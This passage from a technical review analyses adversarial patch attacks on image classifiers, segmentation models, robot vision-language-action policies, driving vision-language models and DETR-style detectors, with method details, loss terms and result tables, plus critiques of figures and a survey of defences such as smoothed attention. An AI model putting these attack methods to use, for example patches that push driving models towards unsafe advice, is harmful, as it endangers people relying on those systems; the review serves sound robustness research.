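The street-scene study by Shekhar and colleagues found the same in segmentation. They trained a patch for each of six convolutional networks and for the transformer SegFormer, using 2,975 images with random scaling and flips. Each patch hurt its own model, but none lowered another model's score (mean intersection over union) more than 0.0023 below its score with a random-noise control patch. This was true even among the three PIDNets, which are different sizes of one design. There was therefore practically no transfer, either between two convolutional networks or between a convolutional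 network and SegFormer. The patches were always in the centre of the image during training, and varying their position might have made them less specific to one model.

The usual way to improve transfer is to train a patch on several surrogate models at once. Brown and colleagues did this in 2017, and *ImageNet-Patch* uses the same method for its ready-made patches. Its surrogates are all convolutional networks, which may be why its patches did far more damage to ResNet-50 than to ViT-B/16 in Kumar and Agarwal's test.

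Attacks on the whole image show a similar gap. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used ResNet-50 to make small changes to images, then tested the images on other models. A standard attack with momentum fooled VGG-16 on 57.9% of images, Swin on 28.1% and ViT on 14.5%. Among the attacks that refine the gradient calculation, the strongest reached 84.6%, 70.9% and 46.3% on the same models. Better attacks narrow the gap, so a low transfer rate may reflect a weak method more than a barrier between architectures.

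### When only the technique transfers

*Vision Transformers*, the 2025 study of realistic patches by Cools and colleagues, tested whether a technique for making patches transfers from convolutional networks to transformers. The technique was designed to hide people from convolutional detectors, and it bends the patch during training to imitate creases in clothing. Cools and colleagues used it to make a new patch for each transformer, with a loss based on that transformer's own output, so the attacker had access to the target throughout. The paper reports success rates from 40.04% to 99.97% and describes the result as the transfer of patches designed for convolutional networks.

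All four targets were ViT-B/16 models fine-tuned to decide whether an image shows a person. They differed in their pretraining:

| Pretrained model | Pretraining, as the study describes it | Accuracy without a patch | People missed with a patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google ViT | With labels, ImageNet-1k | 99.4% | 66.40% |
| Google ViT, 21k version | With labels, ImageNet-21k | 99.4% | 40.04% |
| Meta DINO | Without labels, ImageNet-1k | 95.8% | 99.97% |
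| Meta DINOv3 | Later version of DINO | 94.2% | 65.17% |

Cools and colleagues conclude that more pretraining data makes a model more resistant, mainly because the 21k version did better than the other Google model. But Google's model card lists the other model as also pretrained on ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. If the card is right, the two models differ in fine-tuning, not in the size of the pretraining set. Each patch was also trained for a different number of steps, with 4,015 for the weaker Google model and 3,024 for the stronger one.

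The DINOv3 result has a further problem. The study reports a second, lower set of clean results for this model, in which it recognised only 68.58% of people. By those figures, it missed about 31% of people even without a patch, which would account for almost half of the reported 65.17%.

The study has no convolutional network for comparison and no random-noise control. The control matters because the patches covered 30% to 60% of the image, and covering that much of a picture with anything will hide some people. The closest example of transfer is a single image in which a patch made for the 21k model lowered the other Google model's confidence in "person" from 99.35% to 30.28%, but both models are transformers.

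The results of *Seeing Isn't Believing* call for the same caution. Its attack succeeds on more than 97% of images for both ResNet-50 and Swin when the patch is well positioned, but its generator trains on the target model's output. Only the choice of position transfers, because the attack bases it on Grad-CAM heatmaps from ResNet-50 even when the target is a transformer.

### One patch for both families

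Aggarwal, Tomar and colleagues (*OmniPatch*, 2026) trained a single patch on a transformer (SegFormer) and a convolutional network (PIDNet-S) together, to fool segmentation models that the attacker has never seen. The patch covers 1.9% of a street scene.

The method begins by choosing where to put the patch. It measures how uncertain SegFormer is about each of the 19 classes, picks the worst (poles), and places the patch on or near poles where the uncertainty is highest. Training then has two stages of ten epochs each:

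- In the first stage, only SegFormer is involved. The loss gives more weight to pixels that SegFormer labels correctly, so the patch spends its effort on new errors.
- The second stage averages the loss over both surrogates. It gives more weight to pixels whose predicted class probabilities the patch already shifts a lot.

The two surrogates' gradients often conflict in the second stage, so Aggarwal and colleagues add the term

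L_align = −cos(g_transformer, g_CNN)

which is lowest when both gradients point the same way. This is the cos θ from the start of the section, used as a training goal. Other terms draw SegFormer's attention to the patch, break up the boundaries between regions and keep the patch's texture smooth.

The scores below are mean intersection over union, and the third column is for the patch that Shekhar and colleagues made on PIDNet-S alone:

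| Model | Random patch | PIDNet-S patch | OmniPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-S (surrogate) | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.730 |
| SegFormer (surrogate) | 0.743 | – | 0.678 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.862 | 0.739 |
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.753 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.641 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.685 | 0.685 | 0.604 |

The older patch had no effect on the four unseen models, while OmniPatch lowered their scores by 0.06 to 0.15. Part of the difference may come from position, since the older patch always sat in the centre. But even a score of zero on the pole class would lower a 19-class average by at most 0.053, so covering up poles can't explain the larger drops. Testing a random patch in OmniPatch's positions would show how much position contributes.

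All four unseen models are convolutional, and two of them are larger versions of the surrogate PIDNet-S. The results therefore show that a patch optimized on a convolutional network and a transformer together transfers to new convolutional networks, but they don't test transfer to a new transformer. Aggarwal and colleagues started with SegFormer because they expected transformers to be easier to disrupt, yet SegFormer lost 0.065, less than three of the four unseen networks did. It had lost 0.36 to the patch that Shekhar and colleagues made for it alone. Optimizing the patch for a second surrogate as well may have weakened the attack on the transformer, but Aggarwal and colleagues also had to shrink SegFormer's input, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

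### Is one direction easier?

The clearest difference between directions comes from *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack*. These are the success rates when any wrong answer counts:

| Patch made for | Average share of the image | Gradient patch on ResNet-152 | Gradient patch on ViT-B | Photograph piece on ResNet-152 | Photograph piece on ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 10.00% | 100% | 5.3% | 100% | 7.5% |
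| ViT-B | 13.84% | 19.6% | 100% | 24.7% | 100% |
| MLP-Mixer | 14.76% | 21.6% | 11.0% | 30.5% | 15.7% |

In this study, patches made for ViT fooled ResNet more than three times as often as patches made for ResNet fooled ViT. The ViT patches were also almost 40% larger, because the attack searches for the smallest patch that works and fooling ViT took a larger one. Patches made for Mixer allow a comparison without this size difference, since the same patches were tested on both models, and they still fooled ResNet about twice as often as ViT.

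This gap may have little to do with the adversarial pattern. Gu and colleagues found ResNet more sensitive than DeiT to natural corruption, and covering 14% of an image with random noise might produce a similar gap. The study did not test random-noise patches as a control, and its ResNet and ViT lacked the matched training that Gu and colleagues used.

Across the published results, transfer from convolutional networks to transformers is not consistently easier or harder than transfer the other way. Gu et al. and Shekhar et al. found almost no transfer in either direction, and OmniPatch tests only one kind of target. No study seems to have trained universal patches of equal size on matched networks from both families, then tested transfer in both directions with random patches as a baseline.

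### Robot policies and their ancestors

Researchers have recently studied how closely related two models must be for a patch to transfer in larger systems. Most models that control robots from images and instructions are fine-tuned versions of a public vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, tested whether an attacker could develop a patch on the public model, the "ancestor", and use it against the robot without access to the robot's model.

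The paper's best attack trains a patch to push each image token away from its value in the clean image, just before the language model receives it. Later in training, the attack also weakens the traces of the objects and relations named in the instruction, which it measures in the language model's middle layers. The patch covers 5% of the image and appears at random positions.

The target here is OpenVLA, whose ancestor is Prismatic-7B. The table gives the share of simulated tasks that the robot completed, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

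| Patch | What the surrogate shares with OpenVLA | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 68.75% |
| Random noise | – | 48.98% |
| Made on PaliGemma-3B | Different language model, partly similar visual encoder | 48.73% |
| Made on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Same base language model, different visual encoder | 43.78% |
| Made on Prismatic-7B | Direct ancestor | 33.20% |

Patches transfer less well when the surrogate is less closely related to the target. Patches from a surrogate that shares only the language model beat random noise by about 5 points, while those from OpenVLA's direct ancestor, Prismatic, beat it by almost 16. Pang and colleagues conclude that a shared language model isn't enough for strong transfer. The visual encoder is the most likely source of the other 11 points, but Prismatic also shares the layers that connect the encoder to the language model, and all of these parts were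 trained together. A surrogate with OpenVLA's full visual encoder and a different language model would isolate the encoder's effect. PaliGemma comes closest, since its encoder is based on SigLIP, one of the two networks in OpenVLA's encoder, but its patches did no better than noise.

The images used to train a patch mattered much less than whether the target model descended from the model the patch was trained on. OpenVLA completed 32.90% of tasks when the patches were trained on photographs of real robots instead of the simulator's images. Patches trained on Prismatic also worked on UniVLA, which, like OpenVLA, descends from Prismatic. UniVLA completed 45.95% of tasks with these patches, compared with 67.55% under random noise.

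Patches made using a model's ancestor don't always transfer to that model. The robot model π0.5 descends from PaliGemma, but its success rate was 93.6% with PaliGemma patches, only slightly below the 94.6% with random noise. Pang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changed π0.5 too much, and that it smooths out the disturbance because it produces movements by removing noise in several steps. The second explanation looks weaker on its own, because Tae and Lee's white-box patch succeeded against the related model π0, which removes noise in the same way.

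Lu and colleagues try to make patches less dependent on one surrogate. While training the patch, they also add a faint change to each image that counteracts the patch. The patch then has to rely on features that still work despite this change, which they expect other models to share. When Pang and colleagues adapted this attack to Prismatic, OpenVLA completed 41.50% of tasks, so the attack transferred, but less well than Pang and colleagues' own method.

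### Driving models

Much higher transfer rates appear in *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, by Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025). They placed patches on simulated bus shelters and billboards to make three driving models recommend something dangerous, such as accelerating towards a pedestrian. They optimised each patch from a model's outputs alone, with about 6,000 queries. Their measure is

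transfer rate = success rate on the target / success rate on the surrogate

so 1 means that the patch works equally well on both. These are the success rates at a pedestrian crossing:

| Patch made for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The published transfer rates range from 0.73 to 0.91 at the crossing and from 0.75 to 0.92 on a motorway. One value in each set doesn't follow the formula. LeapVAD's patch did slightly better on OmniDrive than on LeapVAD itself, which gives a rate of 1.01, but the paper lists 0.85. That figure appears to come from dividing by the success rate of OmniDrive's own patch on OmniDrive. Correcting this raises the average at the crossing from 0.815 to 0.84.

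A transfer rate like this can be inflated if the models often give unsafe advice without the adversarial patch. If each model recommended the dangerous action in 40% of frames with an ordinary poster on the shelter, the Dolphins patch would add 36 percentage points on Dolphins and 18.3 on OmniDrive, and the transfer rate would fall from 0.77 to 0.51. Fernandez and colleagues measured how often each model gave unsafe advice with no patch, but they don't list those rates beside the results, and they didn't test a random patch. A patch optimised on all three models at once succeeded 63.5% to 69.8% of the time, no better than the patch made for LeapVAD alone. This also suggests that some of the effect isn't specific to the patch's pattern.

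Fernandez and colleagues attribute most of the vulnerability to the visual encoders and argue that similar encoders explain the strongest transfer. The differences between pairs are too small to be strong evidence for this explanation, since each pair had only five trials of 8 to 12 frames. All three encoders are transformers, so the high rates don't show whether the same posters would fool a car that uses a convolutional network.

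## Patches against transformer-based object detectors

A classifier gives one label for the whole image, so a successful attack doesn't show how far the patch's effect reached. An object detector draws a box around each object, so if a patch in one corner makes it miss a car in the opposite corner, the effect must have crossed the image. Detectors with global self-attention should be especially prone to such failures. The most dramatic results come from white-box attacks on the detection transformer DETR, but those experiments included no convolutional detector, and the studies that compare transformer and convolutional detectors used weaker attacks.

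### How DETR finds objects

DETR, introduced in 2020, feeds the output of a convolutional backbone, usually a ResNet, into a transformer. The backbone shrinks the image by a factor of 32 along each side, so an 800 by 800 pixel image becomes a 25 by 25 grid of vectors, which become 625 tokens. Unlike DeiT's tokens, these already contain information from overlapping regions of the image, so a patch changes several of them.

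The transformer's encoder uses self-attention to update each token with information from all the others. The decoder starts with 100 learned vectors called object queries, each of which can produce one detection. Cross-attention adds information from the image to these vectors, using queries computed from the object queries and keys and values computed from the encoder's output tokens. The model then converts each object query's final vector into class probabilities and box coordinates. For most object queries in a typical image, the most probable class is "no object".

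A patch can hide an object without overlapping it. Suppose a patch in the corner gives one token a key that scores highly against queries from all over the image. The tokens on a distant car then take much of their new content from the corner instead of from the rest of the car. The decoder receives these altered tokens, and the object query that would have detected the car predicts "no object".

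Most studies of detectors report mean average precision (mAP). A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box closely enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each class, average precision summarises what fraction of reported boxes are correct and what fraction of real objects the detector finds as the confidence threshold varies. The standard score on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, averages this over 80 classes and ten overlap thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Missed objects and confident false detections both lower the score.

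### A patch in the corner of the image

In 2022, Lovisotto and colleagues adapted Attention-Fool to DETR and tested it on 100 COCO images. They centred the patch 80 pixels from the top and left edges, where it covered less than 0.64% of the image. They ran the attack for 1,000 steps, aiming to make DETR report "no object". Its attention term rewarded high logits for a single token at the patch's position in the first encoder layer only.

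A patch can also hide an object simply by covering it. To exclude this effect, they ignored every predicted or real box with more than half of its area on the patch. These are the mAP scores with a patch of 64 by 64 pixels:

| Backbone | No attack | Cross-entropy | Attention term alone | Both | Both, with one clean token put back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 53.00 | 34.91 | 29.52 | 21.03 | 51.85 |
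| ResNet50, dilated | 54.25 | 17.67 | 15.03 | 7.34 | 52.92 |
| ResNet101 | 54.41 | 31.76 | 2.05 | 2.07 | 48.85 |
| ResNet101, dilated | 56.74 | 34.71 | 10.18 | 4.19 | 56.61 |

The dilated versions have a finer grid, with at least 2,500 tokens instead of 625.

With ResNet101, the combined attack cut mAP from 54.41 to 2.07, so a small patch in the corner hid nearly everything else in the image. The attention term alone did just as well, although it includes no information about the detector's output. With ResNet50, the combined attack left an mAP of 21.03. Lovisotto and colleagues conclude that larger models are more vulnerable, but they tested only two backbone sizes, and mAP also fell to 7.34 with the dilated ResNet50. Smaller patches did less damage. At 48 by 48 pixels, the combined attack left an mAP of 9.80 with ResNet101 and 34.88 with ResNet50.

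The last column comes from a test of how the attack works. Lovisotto and colleagues ran the backbone on the attacked image, then replaced only the targeted token with the same token from the clean image. This restored nearly all of the lost mAP, so the damage passed almost entirely through that token. The same replacement hardly raised mAP for patches made with cross-entropy alone (from 31.76 to 33.35 with ResNet101), so those patches act through several tokens. Unlike an attention map, this tests the cause directly. But replacing the token restores both its key and its value, so the test doesn't separate the effect of the attention that the token attracted from the effect of the content that it passed on.

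It is surprising that one token can dominate attention in DETR. To receive half of the attention weight, a token needs a logit lead of about 6.4 over the others when there are 625 tokens and 7.8 when there are 2,500, compared with 5.3 in DeiT. Lovisotto and colleagues suspect that the step from backbone to encoder is fragile because the backbone can produce very large activations. This is plausible because the standard DETR doesn't normalise the backbone's output before the first attention step, whereas ViT and DeiT normalise their tokens before every attention step. A patch that causes large activations in DETR can therefore also create a very long key vector. The projection weights are a less likely explanation, since the largest singular value of the combined query and key projections is 7.93 in DETR's first encoder layer, lower than in any of the five later layers.

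The argument about weak gradients applies less well to DETR. In the first encoder layer of the dilated ResNet50 version, the gradient through the attention weights is about a fifth of the gradient through the values, a much higher ratio than in the early layers of ViT or DeiT. Adding an attention term for that layer to the cross-entropy loss still lowered mAP by 10 to 31 points more than cross-entropy alone.

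In August 2026, Jayasundara and colleagues tested more directly whether an attack should target logits or attention weights. They changed the whole image slightly, rather than adding a patch, to push the attention of tokens on objects towards a fixed pattern. When the pattern spread attention evenly over all tokens, the mAP of DETR with ResNet50 fell from 42.1 to 0.97 if the loss used the logits, and to 7.96 if it used the attention weights. When the pattern reversed the order of the logits, mAP fell to 1.28 and 7.45 respectively.

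This supports the claim that attention weights after the softmax are a poor target, at least for whole-image attacks. The softmax probably distorts the gradient's direction, since tokens with almost no attention weight contribute almost nothing to the gradient. Small gradients alone can't explain the result, because the attack uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient.

### Why deformable attention needs a different attack

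Deformable DETR, a later version that trains faster, doesn't compare each query with every key. Each query has a reference point in the image and reads the values at only a few points around it, such as four. For one attention head, the output for query q is

output(q) = Σ_k A(q, k) · v(p(q) + Δp(q, k))

where p(q) is the reference point, Δp(q, k) is the offset to the k-th sampling point, v is the value found there and A(q, k) is its attention weight. The model computes both the offsets and the weights from the query's own vector.

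Attention-Fool works mainly by changing the key of a token under the patch so that the token attracts more attention weight. Deformable attention has no keys, so this method is blocked. A token affects only the queries that already sample its position, and those queries set its weight. *Attention Deficit is Ordered! Fooling Deformable Vision Transformers with Collaborative Adversarial Patches* (Alam, Alouani and colleagues, 2023) gives two related reasons why attention hijacking fails here: some queries don't sample even the most popular token, and the points that each query samples change with the image.

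Their own attack changes where the queries look. It chooses a target location T and adjusts a patch to reduce the average of

(p(q) + Δp(q, k) − T)²

over all queries and sampling points, which draws the points towards T. In the collaborative version, one patch redirects the sampling points towards a second patch, and the attacker optimises the second patch to raise the detector's loss. In the standalone version, a single patch does both jobs.

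The patch that redirects the points still has to affect distant queries, because each query's offsets depend on its own vector. It can do this through the backbone, whose receptive fields are large, or through successive attention layers, where a token that samples the patch takes on some of its content and other tokens may sample that token in the next layer. The need to affect distant queries would explain why Alam and colleagues found that several redirecting patches worked better than one, and that an even layout worked better than a random one. Spread through successive layers fits less well with their finding that models with more attention layers were harder to attack, since extra layers give the effect more chances to spread.

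On Deformable DETR, both the collaborative and the standalone attack reduced average precision to 0% on COCO. The patches were 12 to 48 pixels wide in a 768-by-768-pixel image, so even the largest covered less than 0.4% of it. An attack based on Attention-Fool and Patch-Fool did little damage, even with larger patches. Alam and colleagues also attacked MVDeTr, which combines seven camera views of the same scene. Patches covering about 0.1% of the total view area reduced its detection accuracy to 0%. The attack also worked when the redirecting patches and the target patches were in different cameras' views, because a token in one view can have sampling points in another.

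Deformable attention therefore doesn't protect a detector from an attacker who knows how it works. The standalone patch also reached 0%, so a second patch isn't necessary. It is less clear how much the redirection contributes, because the comparisons include no patch optimised on the detector's loss alone. Attacks that moved the sampling points without using the detector's loss needed larger patches. The attack's loss also has a term that raises the scores of all of a query's sampling points before the softmax, but raising them all equally leaves the attention weights unchanged.

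The exact figures may also be unreliable. Alam and colleagues evaluated their attacks on only 40 images, and their published equations add the patch's values to the image without limiting the result to the valid brightness range. If their code also omits this limit, a 12-pixel patch may have used values that no image file could hold.

### A patch on the object

Both attacks need access to the detector they target. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Localized Query Attack Toward Transformer-Based Visible Object Detectors*, instead made a patch using DETR and tested it on five other detection transformers. They placed the patch on the object, in this case a person, because they found that attention in DETR is strongest between nearby tokens on the same object. They argue that a single patch can't easily attract both person tokens and background tokens, because the two are so different.

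Their encoder loss rewards attention between the patch's tokens and the other tokens in the same person's box. A second loss targets the decoder, where a shortcut adds each object query's old vector to the information from cross-attention. Wang and colleagues found that the old vector dominates more in later decoder layers, which leaves the patch with less influence, so this loss reduces the old vector's share of the result. That increases the share of all the image tokens, not just the patch's. A third loss raises the probability of "no object", and a fourth keeps the patch smooth.

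The table shows results on INRIA Person, a set of pedestrian photographs. The scores count a box as correct at an overlap of 0.5, and the last three columns show how many points each patch removed. The ordinary patch uses no attention loss:

| Detector | Backbone | Score without a patch | Ordinary patch | Patch-Fool | Wang and colleagues' patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional DETR | ResNet50 | 75.04 | 38.29 | 56.30 | 68.53 |
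| Anchor DETR | ResNet50 | 80.87 | 32.74 | 33.75 | 64.38 |
| DAB-DETR | ResNet50 | 79.81 | 26.35 | 33.88 | 60.37 |
| Deformable DETR | ResNet50 | 81.19 | 36.48 | 42.54 | 56.62 |
| DINO | Swin Transformer | 84.98 | 16.68 | 12.53 | 38.45 |

(This DINO is a detector, unrelated to Meta's pretrained models of the same name.)

The patch is 13% as high as the person's box. If the box is 2.5 times as high as it is wide, the patch covers about 4% of it, so covering the person can't explain most of the loss. On COCO photographs of people, the patch removed between 31 and 48 points. The paper gives the average as 33.82, but its figures for the five detectors average 39.2. The lead over the next best method is therefore about 10 points, not the reported 5.

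Most of the improvement comes from the encoder loss. Adding it to the ordinary patch raised the average damage on INRIA Person from 30 points to 51, and also adding the decoder loss raised it to 58. The weighting of the losses matters almost as much as the encoder loss. The full method adjusts the weights during training. With equal weights, it caused only 38 points of damage, slightly less than the best competing attack.

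These results show that patches can transfer between detection transformers, even to one with deformable attention, but not that attention causes the transfer. Four of the five detectors use a ResNet50 backbone, which is also the usual choice for DETR, and the patch did the least damage to the fifth, which has a different backbone. Even the ordinary patch lowered Deformable DETR's score by 36 points. Testing the same patch on a convolutional detector with a ResNet50 backbone would show how much of the effect comes from the backbone.

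Wang and colleagues also displayed the patch on a tablet and filmed the scene with a phone. Anchor DETR and Deformable DETR missed people in the published frames, but the paper gives no success rate and notes that lighting and viewing angle made a considerable difference.

### Convolutional and transformer detectors under the same attack

Convolutional detectors are also easy to fool with patches, so a collapse like DETR's is not unique to transformers. DPatch, a 2018 attack on Faster R-CNN and YOLO, used one 40-by-40-pixel patch for all images. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) list its effect as a fall in mAP from 65.70 to 0. That score alone doesn't show that the detectors missed real objects, because confident false detections on the patch would also lower it.

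Direct comparisons are rare, partly because researchers mostly attack convolutional detectors. *Adversarial Patch and Camouflage Attacks on Aerial Object Detection* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviewed 107 papers on attacks and defences. YOLO models were by far the most frequent target, and only a few studies tested transformers.

MohajerAnsari and colleagues ran the same black-box attack, PatchBandit, on three detectors. YOLOv5 predicts all its boxes in one pass. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then classifies them. YOLOS, despite its name, is a plain vision transformer that processes the image tokens together with extra tokens that each predict one object.

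PatchBandit sees only the detector's boxes and confidence scores. It repeats three steps:

- It picks a position for the patch, learning from earlier attempts which kinds of position work best.
- It tries random variations of the pixels and moves the patch towards those that lowered the confidence most.
- If progress stalls, it makes the patch larger.

The attack tries to suppress the class that the detector first reported with the highest confidence. It succeeds if the highest confidence for that class anywhere in the image falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or below. These are the success rates:

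| Detector | Type | Growing patch | Median area | Fixed 80-pixel patch | Fixed 160-pixel patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Convolutional | 89.7% | 0.92% | 66.2% | 79.6% |
| YOLOv5 | Convolutional | 77.5% | 8.32% | 48.2% | 71.1% |
| YOLOS | Transformer | 59.1% | 8.32% | 36.0% | 55.4% |

YOLOS was the hardest detector to fool at every patch size. This is compatible with the white-box results on DETR, because Attention-Fool raises logits inside the encoder and PatchBandit has no access to them. As with Bai and colleagues' black-box texture attack on DeiT, a search that uses only the model's outputs is unlikely to exploit attention precisely.

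PatchBandit chooses patch positions partly by how close they are to an object, so it mostly tests whether a patch can hide something nearby, while Lovisotto and colleagues tested whether a patch can hide distant objects. YOLOS also has no convolutional backbone, so it lacks the transition that may make DETR fragile. A white-box attack on the same three detectors would show whether YOLOS keeps its advantage.

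Some of the paper's figures can't be right as printed. It lists a drop in confidence of 0.075 for Faster R-CNN, but reports that 89.7% of images met a rule requiring a drop of at least 0.25. The 0.075 can't be the median or the average over successful attacks, because both must be at least 0.25. It can't be the mean over all images either, because confidence on the other 10.3% would have to rise by an average of about 1.4, and it can't rise by more than 1. The success rates may still be correct, but the listed drops can't be used to compare the detectors.

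The number of calls to the detector is also uncertain. One table lists a median of 1,079 calls for YOLOv5 and 177 for Faster R-CNN, while another lists 49 and 8. The larger figures are about 22 times the smaller ones for both detectors, so the smaller ones probably count rounds of the attack. For YOLOS, the transformer, both tables list 290. If that also counts rounds, the attack on YOLOS took thousands of calls.

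*Investigating the Robustness and Properties of Detection Transformers (DETR) Toward Difficult Images* (Zou, Zhang and Wijaya, 2023) compares detectors on 128 COCO images with adversarial stickers of random size pasted at random positions. YOLOv5 scored 54.8 mAP, DETR 51.2 and Faster R-CNN 49.5. The paper gives no scores for the same images without stickers, so these figures don't show which detector lost the most accuracy. DETR with ResNet101 scores 43.5 mAP on the full COCO validation set, so the 128 images must be easier than average, and the stickers may have done little harm.

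In one example image, DETR classified the sticker as a person with 96% confidence. In the individual examples, stickers that touched no object left the other detections unaffected, while those that overlapped an object sometimes lowered the accuracy for other objects too. Global attention alone therefore doesn't make a distant sticker harmful to DETR. The corner patches of Lovisotto and colleagues affected distant objects because the attacker optimised them for each model.

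DETR also did better than the convolutional detectors when Zou and colleagues blacked out random squares of the image. With 20% of the squares missing, it scored 34.2 mAP, compared with 30.4 for YOLOv5 and 29.9 for Faster R-CNN. DeiT likewise did better than ResNet under random damage.

Zou and colleagues also found a possible weak point in DETR's decoder. A single object query produced about 7.5% of the model's confident detections, and removing its output lowered mAP from 43.5 to 36.7 with ResNet101. They expect this reliance on one query to make DETR more vulnerable to attacks, but they didn't test a patch aimed at it.

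None of these studies shows whether a detector's architecture affects its vulnerability to patches. A better test would compare DETR and Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet backbone, place a patch in the same corner, optimise it with full access to each detector and ignore boxes on the patch. No such experiment seems to have been published.

### Transfer from DETR to Faster R-CNN

The best evidence on transfer between transformer-based and convolutional detectors comes from whole-image attacks. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024) used each of four versions of DETR to generate small changes to images, then tested the changed images on the other versions and on Faster R-CNN. Their transfer rate is the target model's loss in average precision divided by the loss in the model used to generate the attack.

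Nazeri and colleagues found that PGD attacks on COCO transferred almost fully within the DETR family, at rates of 94% to 109%. Transfer rates for Faster R-CNN were between 51% and 71% across all the standard attacks they tried. They call this transfer limited and suggest that combining different detectors could be a defence.

The attack transfers less well to Faster R-CNN than to other DETRs, but the effect is still considerable. In one PGD attack, DETR with ResNet50 lost 32.5 points and the transfer rate to Faster R-CNN was 54.8%, so Faster R-CNN lost about 18 points even though it wasn't used to create the attack.

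On KITTI, a set of street scenes for driving research, the transfer rates for Faster R-CNN were higher, at 72% to 106%. This is partly due to the measure, because Faster R-CNN started at 55.3 on KITTI and DETR with ResNet50 at 37.8, so Faster R-CNN could lose more points. A PGD attack with a transfer rate of 77.6% reduced Faster R-CNN's score by about 47% and DETR's by 88%.

The Faster R-CNN in these tests has a ResNet50 backbone. Attacks made on DETR with ResNet101 transferred to it about as well as those made on DETR with ResNet50, so transfer doesn't require a backbone of the same depth.

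These rates probably overstate how well an Attention-Fool patch would transfer. A whole-image attack can disturb the convolutional features everywhere, and Faster R-CNN relies on similar features. But an Attention-Fool patch does nearly all its damage through one token in the transformer encoder, and Faster R-CNN has no such encoder. Wang and colleagues' patch might transfer better because it sits on the object, but they tested it only on other detection transformers.

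## Defences that limit attention or treat suspicious tokens

When Lovisotto and colleagues put one clean token back into DETR's encoder, the detector recovered nearly all of its lost accuracy. A real defence has no clean copy of the image, but it can limit how much any token affects the others, or try to find and alter the tokens under the patch.

Good results against existing patches are weak evidence that limiting attention or treating suspicious tokens works, because an attacker who knows about the defence can design a new patch to defeat it. An adaptive attack tests for this by optimising the patch against the defended model. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, note that stronger adaptive attacks had already broken several patch defences without proofs of robustness.

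### Smoothing the softmax

Gu and colleagues proposed dividing every attention logit by a temperature T greater than 1 before the softmax. They call this Smoothed Attention:

weight of token j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

where z_j is token j's logit. This divides the attacked token's lead over the other tokens by T. With 197 tokens, and equal logits for the other 196, the weights are:

| T | Weight with a lead of 9.9 | Weight with a lead of 5.3 | Lead needed for a weight of 99% |
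|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 50% | 9.9 |
| 1.5 | 78.7% | 14.7% | 14.8 |
| 2 | 41.5% | 6.7% | 19.7 |
| 4 | 5.7% | 1.9% | 39.5 |

A temperature of 2 cuts an attention weight of 99% to about 41%. But it also flattens attention the model needs. A useful token that gets half the weight on a clean image gets only 6.7% after smoothing. At very high temperatures, every token gets about 0.5%, and attention becomes a plain average. Gu and colleagues nevertheless report that smoothing made ViT more robust at the temperatures they tried and rarely reduced clean accuracy.

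Gu and colleagues justify smoothed attention with an inequality under which its output on an attacked image is closer to the clean output than ordinary attention's is. They assert this without a general proof, and it can't hold in every case. If a patch changes nothing, ordinary attention reproduces the clean output exactly, so smoothing can't bring it closer. The inequality is more plausible when one token has taken nearly all the attention weight, which is the case they had in mind.

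An attacker can respond by raising the patch's logit further. At T = 2, the logit must exceed those of other tokens by twice as much to get the same attention weight. This may not be possible, because ViT and DeiT normalise their tokens before attention, which limits the length of a key. Gu and colleagues don't state whether they optimised new patches against the smoothed models. If they reused old ones, the improvement means little, because moving such a patch by one pixel also makes it almost harmless. Attention-Fool would be a harder test, since it optimises directly for high logits.

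Smoothing helped DeiT and LeViT but made very little difference to Swin, which Gu and colleagues attribute to Swin's design. Smoothing also can't reduce a patch's attention below an equal share. For one aligned patch in DeiT, that share is 0.5%. In Swin's first layer, a 16-pixel patch can fill 16 of the 49 tokens in a window, so it gets 33% even when attention is uniform. Swin's small improvement is therefore weak evidence that attention plays no part in its errors.

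A cap on individual attention weights is more selective, since it leaves small weights nearly unchanged. *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* (2024) combines such a cap with random dropping of attention in models that label every pixel. A cap works best against a patch that relies on one token, because several tokens in a larger patch could each receive the maximum weight.

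### Averages that resist outliers

Limiting attention weights doesn't restrict the value vector an attacked token passes on. If the token still has 40% of the weight, that vector makes up 40% of the average. *Defending against Adversarial Patches with Robust Self-Attention* (Mu and Wagner, 2021) proposed changing the averaging step so that a few unusual tokens can't control the result.

The idea comes from robust statistics. Suppose nine tokens have the value 1 and an attacked token has the value 101. With equal weights, the average is 11, but the median is still 1. A related method, the median of means, splits the tokens into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. With five pairs, four averages are 1 and one is 51, so the result is still 1. The attacker has to corrupt at least half of the groups to control the result.

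However, a median weighted by attention doesn't stop attention hijacking. A weighted median is the value with half the total weight on either side, so a token with 99% of the weight determines it. The method therefore has to ignore the weights, limit them or reduce them for outliers. It may also discard useful information, because a small object that occupies one token can look like an outlier.

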